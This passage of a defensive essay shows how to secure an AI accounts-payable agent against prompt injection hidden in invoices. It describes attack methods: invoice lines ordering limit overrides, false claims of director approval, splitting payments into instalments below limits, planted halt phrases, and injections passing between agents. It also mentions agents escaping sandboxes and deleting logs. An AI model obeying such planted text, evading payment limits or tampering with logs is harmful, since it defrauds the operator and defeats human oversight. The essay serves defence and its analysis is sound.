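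An operator looking for other routes to the same harm should start from the harm itself. For example, the finance department can list every way money leaves the company, including direct debits, card payments, payroll and instructions emailed to the bank, then ask which of them the agent could reach. A list of the agent's tools is a poor starting point, because a browser counts as one tool but may offer dozens of ways to pay.

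### Protecting rules, counters and logs

An attacker who can't avoid a check may try to change the information it uses. Saltzer and Schroeder use the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" to explain why this is hard to rule out. Checking O'Hara's current permissions isn't enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the permissions on the file, or change who is allowed to change them, and so on.

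The company can ask the same question about the agent and a payment of 48,000 euros. The agent may have no permission to edit the limit, but the finance system's administrator account might use the accounts department's shared email address. An agent that could read that mailbox and open a web page could request a new password, follow the link and log in as the administrator. Someone who reviewed the agent's permissions one at a time would not see the danger.

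As well as storing the rules where the agent can't write, the company should therefore make sure that the people who can change them use accounts the agent can't take over. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend requiring two keys for important operations, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes. The company could require both the finance director and an IT administrator to confirm any increase in the limit, so that one stolen password would not be enough to raise it.

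Counters need the same protection, and the day's total must carry over between runs because an attacker may be able to start new runs. If the harness started a run for every email and gave each run its own total, a fraudster who sent ten emails could obtain up to 200,000 euros under a daily limit of 20,000.

The problem grows faster when an agent can start other agents, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note some can. If each run may make 40 tool calls and uses all of them to start new runs, those 40 runs can make 1,600 calls. If those calls also start new runs, the next generation can make 64,000. The harness should count every call toward the limit for the task that started the chain. It should track the payment total by company bank account, since starting more runs doesn't create another account.

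If the harness enforces a daily payment limit by adding up logged payments, deleting a log entry would make room for another payment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a maintenance agent that has write access to most of a company's files. An insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

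ARM, the proxy in *Causality Laundering*, uses a hash chain that can reveal tampering with its log but can't prevent it. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Someone able to rewrite the whole log could recalculate every code and go undetected, unless the company had kept a copy of a recent code elsewhere.

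Even a perfect log of an agent's actions cannot replace a control that stops a payment before it goes through. In a statement from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough. Once a bank transfer has gone through, the log might only help the company explain the loss to its insurer.

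Stock trading offers a precedent for who should control the limits. Some customers send orders to an exchange using their broker's access, often from automated programs. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, adopted in 2010, requires the broker to check these orders against preset financial limits before they reach the market. The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some customers that are themselves brokers. A customer therefore can't loosen the limit on its own orders. A company that buys an agent from a vendor has a similar reason to control the payment limits itself, because the company will bear the loss if a software update relaxes them.

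### Advice from the security agencies

Government agencies now recommend many of the same measures. The US National Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NSA, 2026) on 30 April 2026 as part of a group of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises operators to set constraints that agents cannot override and to have a central program check identity and authority for every request. It also recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

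Some of the agencies' other advice would not produce a hard stop. They suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, but that agent can also be misled by the text it reads. They also recommend that agents keep some functions working when others fail. In the accounts department, the agent could keep sorting invoices while the payee check is offline. The company's own policy ends the run instead, which is safer if an attacker caused the failure but more disruptive if the finance system is just slow.

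The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prevent them from taking high-impact actions without human approval. An agent that can release 20,000 euros a day may not meet the first condition. A company that followed this advice strictly would let the agent prepare payments and have a clerk release them, at least until the company had more experience with the system.

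The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The centre warns against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because attackers may bypass them. Where possible, it also advises organisations to separate the agent, its supporting systems and the service that runs the model.

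Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks they can use. The network should refuse connections by default and permit only those the task requires. If a list of permitted destinations is too blunt, a proxy can hold unusual requests for a person to approve. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, which a proxy can add to requests without exposing them to the agent.

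The advice sets out four levels of network restriction. The lowest gives the agent unrestricted access, while at the highest the agent has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. The accounts department would probably fall in between, since it needs invoices from outside but has no reason to let the agent browse the whole web. A similar scale for computing equipment ends with dedicated hardware for the agent.

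The centre advises using several layers of isolation and testing them regularly, because an agent may discover a weakness in a sandbox's configuration and escape. That risk is another reason to keep the payment limit in the finance system, where it would still apply if the agent got out.

Organisations should also be able to shut down an agent immediately. According to Turner, the operator may need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model, as well as stop its process. The accounts department should also disable the agent's login to the finance system, because a second copy of the agent could still be running on another machine. Whoever is on duty needs permission to disable the login without first finding the developer who built the agent.

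## What instructions in a retrieved document can do to a stop

Once the company has stored its limits where the agent can't edit them, text in an invoice can no longer get the agent to change them, but it can still influence what the model proposes. An invoice might contain an order to ignore a limit, a claim that somebody has approved an exception, a request for payments that no single limit forbids, or a phrase chosen to halt the agent. The company may also want the agent to obey some of its own documents.

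### An order to ignore the limit

Suppose the line beneath the bank details is a plain order to ignore the payment limit and send 48,000 euros to the new account. The model may obey and propose the payment. The harness then compares the 48,000 euros with the 5,000-euro limit and ends the run before any money moves.

The author could try to be more persuasive. OpenAI warns its models about lower-ranking text that uses commands, moral appeals or logical arguments to change how they apply higher-ranking rules. On an invoice, a moral appeal might be that a care home will lose its heating today unless the company pays. A logical argument might be that the limit exists to catch fraud and so can't apply to a genuine invoice. The author could also claim that this is a test system and no real money will move. OpenAI revised its rules in October 2026, and the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates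 Its Model Spec* that models should now treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise.

A model might ignore some of these lines and follow others, and an attacker can search for the ones that work. In tests by He and colleagues, the attacker knew the user's task and the defence, observed the agent's inputs and outputs, and improved the hostile text after each attempt. Established defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed between 29.5 and 82 per cent of the time. A similar search could make the accounts-payable model much more likely to propose 48,000 euros, but it could not change the result of the comparison, which does not take the hostile text as an input.

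An attacker can narrow down the limit through repeated attempts, though. If an invoice for 6,000 euros goes unpaid and one for 4,800 is paid, the limit probably lies between them. The company should assume that a patient fraudster will find the limit and ask for less.

### A claim that somebody approved the payment

According to the line on the original invoice, the finance director had waived the limit. The line would read the same whether the director or a fraudster typed it. The harness can record that it arrived through the invoice mailbox, but that is no evidence that the director agreed. Even an email from her own address might come from someone who has stolen her password. Her authority to waive the limit depends on the company being able to confirm that she is the one using it, which it cannot do from a sentence in the context. The harness therefore ends the run at 48,000 euros, whether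 or not the claim is true.

A well-trained model can help by questioning the claim. In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (US social security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The model should draft the summary, point out the odd line and forward nothing unless the user asks again.

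A similar warning about the invoice would help the clerk, but her answer in the chat should not raise the limit. The model wrote the question she was answering, possibly influenced by the invoice, and might have asked only whether to "go ahead with the overdue invoice". If the harness accepted her "yes" as approval, a fraudster would only need to get the model to write a harmless-sounding question.

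### Raising a limit through a separate channel

Sometimes the director does want to pay 48,000 euros, perhaps for a delivery van. The company can allow such payments with separate-channel approval, in which a person consents to the action through a route that neither the model nor retrieved content can write to.

When the harness halts the run, it saves the arguments of the proposed payment. If the clerk believes the invoice is genuine, she asks for an exception, and the finance system displays those arguments on an approval page. The director logs in with her own credentials, which the agent can't use, and approves or refuses the payment there.

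The approval page should show what the payment tool would receive, not the model's summary of it. The summary might describe an overdue van invoice for which the director has already agreed to waive the limit, while the tool's arguments are 48,000 euros, an account not on the payee list and no purchase order number. A director who reads only the summary may approve the payment based on claims the fraudster wrote. For the same reason, the page should take the supplier's name from the finance system and mark the payment reference as text from the supplier.

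If the director agrees, the finance system stores an approval $v$ with an exact amount $x_v$, a payee account $p_v$ and an expiry time $e_v$. The gateway lets a payment of $x$ euros to account $p$ at time $t$ exceed the limit only if

$$x = x_v,\quad p = p_v,\quad t \le e_v \quad\text{and no earlier payment has used } v$$

If approval for a 48,000-euro van didn't specify the exact amount, it could cover an invoice for 480,000. If it didn't name the payee, a fraudster could redirect the money, and if it had no expiry time, it would remain valid after the order was cancelled. Limiting the approval to one use prevents the company from paying for the same van twice.

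The approval should also specify which rules it waives. The payment for the van exceeds both the single-payment limit and the daily limit, so the director has to waive both. The gateway should then leave the payment out of the ordinary daily total, or the next small invoice would halt the agent. Approving the amount should not add a new account to the payee list. The finance department should add the account separately, after phoning the supplier on a number it already has, because the number on the invoice may belong to the fraudster.

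OpenAI recommends a similar record for an agent's whole task, with the agreed scope stored in structured fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce and audit it. Only the original user or developer may widen the scope, even if an action outside it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope must also include a time after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If only the model applies these rules, they have the same weaknesses as any other prompt rule, but a harness could check the cost and time fields itself.

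Approval can still fail if the director is careless or the fraudster has deceived her too. OpenAI warns that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions may teach users to confirm everything. A director who receives three requests a month can look into each one, but with thirty a day she will probably start approving them without checking. The company should therefore set its ordinary limits high enough that exceptions are rare.

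### Ten payments of 4,800 euros

A fraudster who knows about the 5,000-euro limit can ask for the same 48,000 euros in smaller amounts. They might write on the invoice that the supplier's bank has trouble with large transfers, and request ten instalments of 4,800 euros, each below the single-payment limit.

To see what the daily limit does on its own, suppose the company has no payee list or purchase order rule and has paid nothing yet that day.

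| Instalment | Day's total including this payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,800 euros | Paid |
| 2 | 9,600 euros | Paid |
| 3 | 14,400 euros | Paid |
| 4 | 19,200 euros | Paid |
| 5 | 24,000 euros | Halt |

The company loses 19,200 euros and keeps the other 28,800. The limit of 40 tool calls makes no difference, because reading the mailbox, looking up the supplier and proposing five payments takes only seven.

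More generally, if the daily limit is $D$, the company has already paid $s$, and each instalment is $x$ euros, the loss that day is

$$x\left\lfloor\frac{D-s}{x}\right\rfloor \le D-s$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of payments. Four payments of exactly 5,000 euros would get the fraudster the full 20,000. If the company had already paid 12,000 euros to other suppliers, only one instalment of 4,800 would go through. The daily limit therefore caps the loss at whatever remains of the day's allowance, but does not prevent it.

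A careful fraudster would ask for four instalments and never trigger the halt. Repeating the request on five working days would cost the company 96,000 euros if nobody noticed. The company can add a weekly or monthly limit based on its normal spending. The clerk should also compare each day's payments with the orders behind them, even if the agent has not halted.

The payee list makes a much larger difference. With the list, the run halts at the first instalment to a new account, and the company loses nothing. To steal money within the limits, a fraudster would need to control an account the company already pays, as a dishonest supplier does.

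An outsider who wants only to cause trouble can still send an invoice with a real supplier's name and account number. The company might then pay the supplier 19,200 euros it does not owe, but it would know who had the money and could ask for it back or deduct it from the next bill. A daily cap for each recipient, like the one Ray analysed, would reduce the loss further. With a cap of 5,000 euros, one instalment would go through and the second would halt the run.

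Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case very close to this one in OpenAI's revised rules. A user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under 5,000 dollars without asking, but it must still stop if the bank details change from one month to the next. Clubic says fake-supplier frauds often begin with a request for such a change. OpenAI relies on the model to notice the change, whereas the payee list lets a program detect it by comparing account numbers.

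Some defences try to catch requests that stay within the limits by testing why the model proposed an action. *AttriGuard*, built by He and colleagues, runs the model a second time at each step, with the retrieved text rewritten to weaken any instructions but keep the facts. If the second run does not produce a similar tool call, the system treats the original call as the likely result of an injection. This test might well catch a request for ten instalments, because the clerk asked the agent only to process invoices.

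No fixed attack succeeded against *AttriGuard* in the researchers' tests, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model. *AttriGuard* does not claim that the method is provably robust. The method reduced performance on ordinary tasks by about 3 per cent and used roughly twice as many tokens. It could make losses within the limits less frequent, but the company would still need the limits to cap them. It would be little help against an invoice that states a false amount, since the invoice contains no instruction to weaken.

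Hostile text can also cause harm even if the agent makes no payment. It might lead the model to report that invoice 1183 is genuine and that the clerk should release the money by hand. The stop conditions check only tool calls, so they would not detect a misleading report. He et al. also exclude attacks that work only through the text a model writes. The harness should write its own notice after every halt, stating which rule the payment broke and which account the money would have gone to, to make such a report less convincing.

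### A phrase that halts the agent

The interceptor in the Recuse experiments ended a run when it found a halt notice in a tool result. The model couldn't overrule the interceptor, but anyone who could write a tool result could trigger it. The notice has a published format so that any server can send it and any developer can recognise it. A supplier with a grudge could therefore look up the format, put the notice on an invoice and stop the whole morning's payments. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use the notice to manipulate an agent, and does not present it as a security control. The notice includes an identifier, which helps people match log entries but does not prove who sent the notice.

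A phrase can also match by accident. To count how many agents had acknowledged a halt, Munirathinam at first searched their final messages for words including "recuse". The test account was called "recuse-demo", and that name appears in any list of the server's running processes, so the search counted one agent that had received no halt notice at all. The interceptor looked for a more specific format, but a security newsletter in an accounts mailbox could still match if it quoted the notice in full.

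Whether to allow such a trigger depends on how the harness combines it with the other conditions. Let $h(a,s)$ be true if the hard stop conditions require a halt for proposed action $a$, given trusted records $s$. Let $g(o)$ be true if something in the retrieved text $o$ triggers a halt. The harness can safely combine them with "or":

$$\text{halt} = h(a,s) \lor g(o)$$

If $h(a,s)$ is true, the run ends whatever $o$ contains. Now suppose the harness also looked for a phrase such as "payment verified", and let $c(o)$ be true if it found one. If that phrase could cancel a halt, the rule would become

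$$\text{halt} = h(a,s) \land \lnot c(o)$$

and the author of the invoice could prevent the halt by including the phrase. It follows that retrieved content may cause a stop but must never lift one. The same one-way rule applies after a run has ended, so a later email that says "resume" must not restart the agent.

Having an interceptor is no reason to relax any limit, since an attacker can keep $g$ false by leaving out the phrase.

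The one-way rule makes sense for the accounts department because wrongly lifting a stop could do much more harm than wrongly causing one. If a stranger's text could lift a stop, the company might lose 48,000 euros. A false stop means that some suppliers get their money late and the clerk has to find out what happened, but she can pay urgent invoices by hand in the meantime.

False stops may do more harm for other operators. For example, an intruder would gain a lot by stopping an agent that disconnects infected computers from a network. The one-way rule allows text to trigger a stop but doesn't require operators to provide such a trigger, so this agent's operator should probably leave it out and accept halt orders only from a record that its own security staff control. The accounts department has such a record for payment freezes, so it doesn't need to search emails for halt notices either.

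Even if the company removed the interceptor, an attacker who can't steal money could still interrupt the company's work, because the order to pay 48,000 euros also stops the agent if the model obeys it. The company can reduce the disruption by processing each invoice in a separate run, so that a hostile invoice doesn't delay the others.

An attacker who causes repeated false stops could also weaken the limits indirectly. A clerk who has restarted the agent six times in a morning may ask someone to switch off the check that keeps halting it. If that person agrees, the attacker has removed a stop condition by triggering it repeatedly. Permission to restart a run should therefore not include permission to change its stop conditions, and whoever removes a check should first find out what triggered it.

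### Documents the agent is supposed to follow

Some retrieved documents contain instructions that the agent ought to carry out. Software teams keep instructions in their code repositories for how coding agents should build and test a project. System administrators write runbooks, step-by-step procedures for jobs such as restarting a server. A finance department might keep its month-end procedure in a shared folder and let a clerk ask the agent to follow it. An agent that ignored every instruction in retrieved documents could not do these jobs.

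Under OpenAI's rules, the clerk delegates authority to the month-end procedure when she asks the agent to follow it, but OpenAI does not want the model to carry out every instruction it finds there. In one example, a user asks the assistant to apply the security updates described on a page of a company's internal wiki. The page also contains directions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should pause, explain that someone may have tampered with the page, and ask whether the user wants these changes.

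On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the rules around five values but kept this approach. According to Clubic, models should still ignore instructions in web pages and documents by default, and the wiki example remains. thezvi describes the ranking of instructions as fundamentally unchanged. But the requirement to control side effects, such as spending money and sending emails, now ranks low enough that a user can explicitly override it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its models still fall short of the rules.

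Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would treat the clerk as the one giving the order and the procedure as information about what she wants done. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Claude may therefore have to rely more on its own judgement when someone has altered part of a procedure.

How much authority a user delegates also affects what a defence can do. He and colleagues' defence does not try to cover an agent asked to complete the to-do list in a file, because anyone who can edit the file can make the agent do almost anything by adding an item. They contrast this with a request to read a web page, then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's author can determine which of the two receives the email, but has no authority to have the agent write to Carol.

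A request to "follow the month-end procedure" is like the to-do list, because whoever edits the procedure can choose the agent's actions. A request to "use the procedure to decide which invoices to pay first" is safer, since an altered procedure should affect only the order of payments. If the clerk needs the broader request, a defence that compares the agent's actions with what she asked for gives little protection, because she asked it to do what the document says. The stop conditions still apply, as they don't depend on why the model proposed a payment.

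They should apply even if the procedure is genuine, since the clerk can't delegate more authority than she has. Let $A_{\text{operator}}$ be the actions that the company permits the agent to take, $A_{\text{user}}$ those that the clerk may request, and $A_{\text{document}}$ those that the procedure may direct. Then

$$A_{\text{document}} \subseteq A_{\text{user}} \subseteq A_{\text{operator}}$$

A payment that breaks a limit is outside the largest of these sets, so it is also outside the other two. If the month-end procedure includes an insurance premium of 12,000 euros, the harness should halt the run when the model proposes to pay it. The finance department can remove the premium from the agent's version of the procedure or get the director's approval for that exact payment.

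The company could also give the procedure authority by naming it in the agent's standing instructions. Even then, a sentence in the procedure raising the payment limit would have no effect, because the harness reads the limit from its own settings. If the company wanted the procedure to set the limit, the harness would have to read the limit directly from the procedure, and the company would have to protect the procedure as carefully as the payee list.

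A document can also change after someone decides to trust it. OpenAI mentions a web page that an attacker has corrupted since the user last looked at it. The finance department should therefore approve a particular version of its procedure, store it where neither the agent nor outsiders can edit it, and have the harness load only that version. In a code repository, an outsider's proposed code change can include an edit to the agent's instruction file, so a harness that reviews such proposals should take the file from the version that the project's maintainers have already accepted.

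A procedure might also direct the agent to hand a payment to another agent. OpenAI's 2025 rules require any agent that receives delegated work to keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop. According to thezvi, the new version adds that models should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The company deploying the agent can enforce this by making the second agent use the same payment gateway and counting its payments towards the same daily total.

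## Stop conditions that depend on where data came from

A program outside the model can still base its decision on something a stranger wrote. The payee rule compares the account number in a proposed payment with the finance system's list, but the number may have come from an invoice. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends an invoice for 4,800 euros in another supplier's name. The invoice quotes one of the other supplier's open orders but gives the dishonest supplier's bank details. That account is also on the list, the order is real and the amount is within the limits, so the harness releases the money.

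The company could close this gap by removing the account number from the payment tool's arguments. The model would name a supplier, and the harness would look up the account number in that supplier's record. But agents often need values that aren't on any existing list, such as the address of a customer who has just written in for the first time. To judge such a value, a program needs to know where the value came from.

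### Labels and how they spread

A provenance label is a record, kept outside the model, of where a piece of data came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels for this purpose, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$). Anything computed from untrusted data is itself untrusted. If $z$ is computed from $x$ and $y$, its label is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

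where $\sqcup$ joins two labels. An untrusted discount subtracted from a trusted price therefore gives an untrusted total. A label can also list everyone who could have written to a document, in which case a document made from two others carries both lists.

The company can now add a rule that halts the agent if the payee account does not come from the finance system. The harness would check the payment for the dishonest supplier's invoice as follows.

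| Argument | Source | Label | Must it be trusted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Invoice | Untrusted | Yes | Halt |
| Amount | Invoice | Untrusted | No, the payment limits apply | Pass |
| Purchase order | Invoice | Untrusted | No, the finance system confirms it | Pass |

The new account on the 48,000-euro invoice would fail in the same way, whatever its author claimed about the finance director.

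The rule is hard to apply because the model reads the invoice and the supplier's record in the same context, and nothing in the account number it writes shows which text the number came from. Costa and colleagues therefore give a model's output the joined label of everything the model has read. Once the agent has read one invoice, every argument it writes is untrusted, including an account number copied correctly from the finance system. The harness would therefore halt at the first payment of the day, even if that payment were legitimate.

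The supplier lookup has a similar problem. The agent searches for a name it found on the invoice, and under the spreading rule, an untrusted search term makes the result untrusted too. The company has to make an exception and label account numbers from the lookup as trusted, on the grounds that the lookup can only return accounts that finance staff have entered. But an invoice could determine which listed supplier the agent pays, so the company still needs the order check and the limits.

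### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of a two-model pattern proposed by Simon Willison. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on, and checks each tool call against the operator's policies.

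For the morning's invoices, the program might look roughly like this:

```
for invoice in read_mailbox("invoices"):
    details  = extract(invoice, "supplier, amount, order")
    supplier = look_up_supplier(details.supplier)
    release_payment(supplier.account,
                    details.amount, details.order)
```

The planning model writes this plan before the harness opens the mailbox, so text in an invoice cannot add a step. The interpreter records that the account number came from the lookup.

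The planning model might instead have written a program that takes the account number from the invoice. The interpreter would then trace the account number to the mailbox, and the company's policy would stop the payment. Without a policy, the payment would go through, because the program fixes which tools may run but not the arguments that the quarantined model extracts for them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested CaMeL without such policies on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Across five models, each facing 949 attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The benefit varied widely by model. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have.

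CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, the share that agents completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it sees that output, so the researchers had to document the output format of every tool.

All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send Julie a summary on Slack. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the details to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's design, but the label was lost when the text passed between them.

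The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to the data. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version, but its completion rate on AssetOpsBench tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points. A company that had one agent read invoices and another pay them would need the same separation.

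### FIDES

A CaMeL program has to be written in advance to handle whatever the tools might return. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, instead lets the model choose one action at a time. When a tool returns data less trusted than the context, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the value with its label intact. If the model refers to the account this way, the harness can check the account's source exactly.

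Sometimes the model needs to know what a variable contains before it can choose an action. It can open the variable, which makes its context untrusted from then on, or ask a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. The operator may decide to accept a yes-or-no answer in an otherwise trusted context, because it gives an attacker only one bit of influence. That is reasonable if the question is whether an email contains an invoice, but not if it is whether the finance director has approved a payment, because a single false "yes" is enough for fraud.

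Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, against attacks written with knowledge of the agent's tools. After they corrected for attacks that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 succeeded against a basic agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded against FIDES because the model could open a variable and continue working.

The basic agent completed 98.8 per cent of the banking tasks without policies and 37.5 per cent with them, while FIDES completed 52.5 per cent with them. Many of FIDES's failures were intended, because some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy forbids payments after the agent has read an untrusted file.

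In the paper's formal description of FIDES, a policy violation aborts the run, but in the tests the harness refused the call and told the model about the refusal, so the model could try something else. An operator who wants a hard stop would have to implement the formal version.

### FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tracks provenance without changing how the agent plans. Its monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is a node. An edge connects each event to any later event that may have depended on it. Operators write policies in Datalog, a language for querying databases, whose rules can follow the edges back any number of steps. A simple policy for the accounts department might be:

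```
Untrusted(e) :- FromMailbox(e).
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Untrusted(d).
Deny(a)      :- Payment(a), Untrusted(a).
```

An event is untrusted if it came from the mailbox or depends on another untrusted event. The monitor denies any untrusted payment. Because each model output depends on the whole context, this policy would deny every payment after the first invoice.

The researchers therefore wrote a policy that checks individual actions and their arguments to see whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In the accounts department, a similar policy could require the account number in the call to match the one the finance system returned for that supplier earlier in the run. The model could then copy the digits itself, because the monitor would compare them with the original record.

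The paper compares this provenance policy with FIDES's policy, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Each setting had five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In the results below, the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps the model resist attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 83.7% | 14.1% |
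| Filter that removes unneeded tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy allowed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks as the FIDES policy, with about the same security. However, the comparison used AgentDojo's own agent, apparently without the hidden variables that help FIDES avoid violations, so it compares the two policies more fairly than the two systems.

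FORGE had blocked some of the attacks that were counted as successful. Without these, the success rates fall to 0.3 per cent for the FIDES policy and 0.2 per cent for the provenance policy. The remaining successful attacks affected the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check. Like the tested version of FIDES, FORGE blocks actions without ending the run.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Labelling data and writing policies for every tool takes work. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a much coarser rule that needs no labels. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

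- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person's approval.

The accounts-payable agent has all three, since it reads strangers' invoices, uses the finance system and releases payments. The company could have a clerk release the payments, or give the agent only invoices from trusted senders. Having a clerk release payments is safer, because a fraudster could still take over a trusted supplier's email account. The agent couldn't do its job without access to the finance system.

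The rule has no threshold, so a 60-euro electricity bill needs the same supervision as a 4,900-euro invoice. But the company can check most of the rule before deployment from a list of the agent's tools and data sources, and nobody has to work out how a label should spread through a language model.

Meta allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An agent can also start a new session with an empty context, but this helps only if no untrusted text enters that session. If one session reads the invoices and leaves notes for another that makes payments, the notes are untrustworthy input, and the paying session has all three properties again.

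### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, uses the term "label creep" for labels that spread until an agent becomes unusable, and concludes that operators need safe ways to relax labels. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, try to reduce how often an agent triggers the rules. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but receives the policy for each tool and the label of its own context, so it can plan to leave a variable closed if opening it would prevent a later action.

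Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, and it labels the data trusted if the user agrees. If a harmless email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia completed 73.2 per cent of tasks and needed about 19 human decisions in all. FIDES completed slightly more, 75.7 per cent, but needed about 37. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without any human decision, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that sought approval for every consequential action.

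These counts come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would reject actions caused by an injection. They leave the design of the approval screen to later work. For invoices, the wording of the request matters a lot, because a clerk who endorsed a whole invoice would make its bank details trusted along with its amount. She should be able to endorse only a single field, after checking it against another source. Because her decision relaxes a stop condition, she should make it through a separate channel.

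The operator can also limit the damage from label creep by halting only on specific warning signs, such as an untrusted account number. An agent that reads invoices will normally have an untrusted context, so halting on that would end every run.

### When untrusted text chooses the action

Suppose the company lets the agent pay final reminders at once and hold other invoices for a weekly review. A fraudster can avoid the review by writing "final reminder" at the top of an invoice, and every argument of the payment may still have an acceptable label. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among branches that the plan already contains.

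The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, their plans need about ten times as many tool calls and branches as plans for AgentDojo. An attacker can display a fake button so that the model reading the screen reports the wrong state and the program takes a dangerous branch. The paper adds redundant checks of the screen's contents.

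FIDES restricts direct flows of data, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still achieve or learn things through the agent's choice of actions. They consider non-interference, which would cover both, too restrictive to be practical. In one of their banking tasks, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large amount, which the researchers had labelled trusted, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. The agent broke no rule, even though whoever makes a transaction chooses its amount and could use it to trigger the password change.

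*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. The limits specify which websites and tools the branch may use and, where COBRA has a description of the site's operations, which values the branch may send. Proxies then check every web request and tool call, rather than every mouse click, against the current branch's limits.

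None of the benchmark's 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA. On the 74 cases that simpler agents could also run, 89.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against a plain two-model design. COBRA kept 97 per cent of that design's performance on ordinary tasks. The result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the same researchers built the defence and the benchmark. The benchmark also counts an attack as successful only if the action breaks a limit, so it would miss attacks that steer the agent to a harmful action within the limits.

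The accounts department should therefore apply the same halt conditions on every branch that leads to a payment. The words "final reminder" could then bring a payment forward but not redirect it. If only the weekly review would catch a certain kind of fraud, the invoice's contents should not determine whether that review takes place.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool for investigating an agent's run. It traces both copied content and influence on the agent's choices. It works offline, so it could help the company understand a bad payment but not stop one.

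### A false record in the finance system

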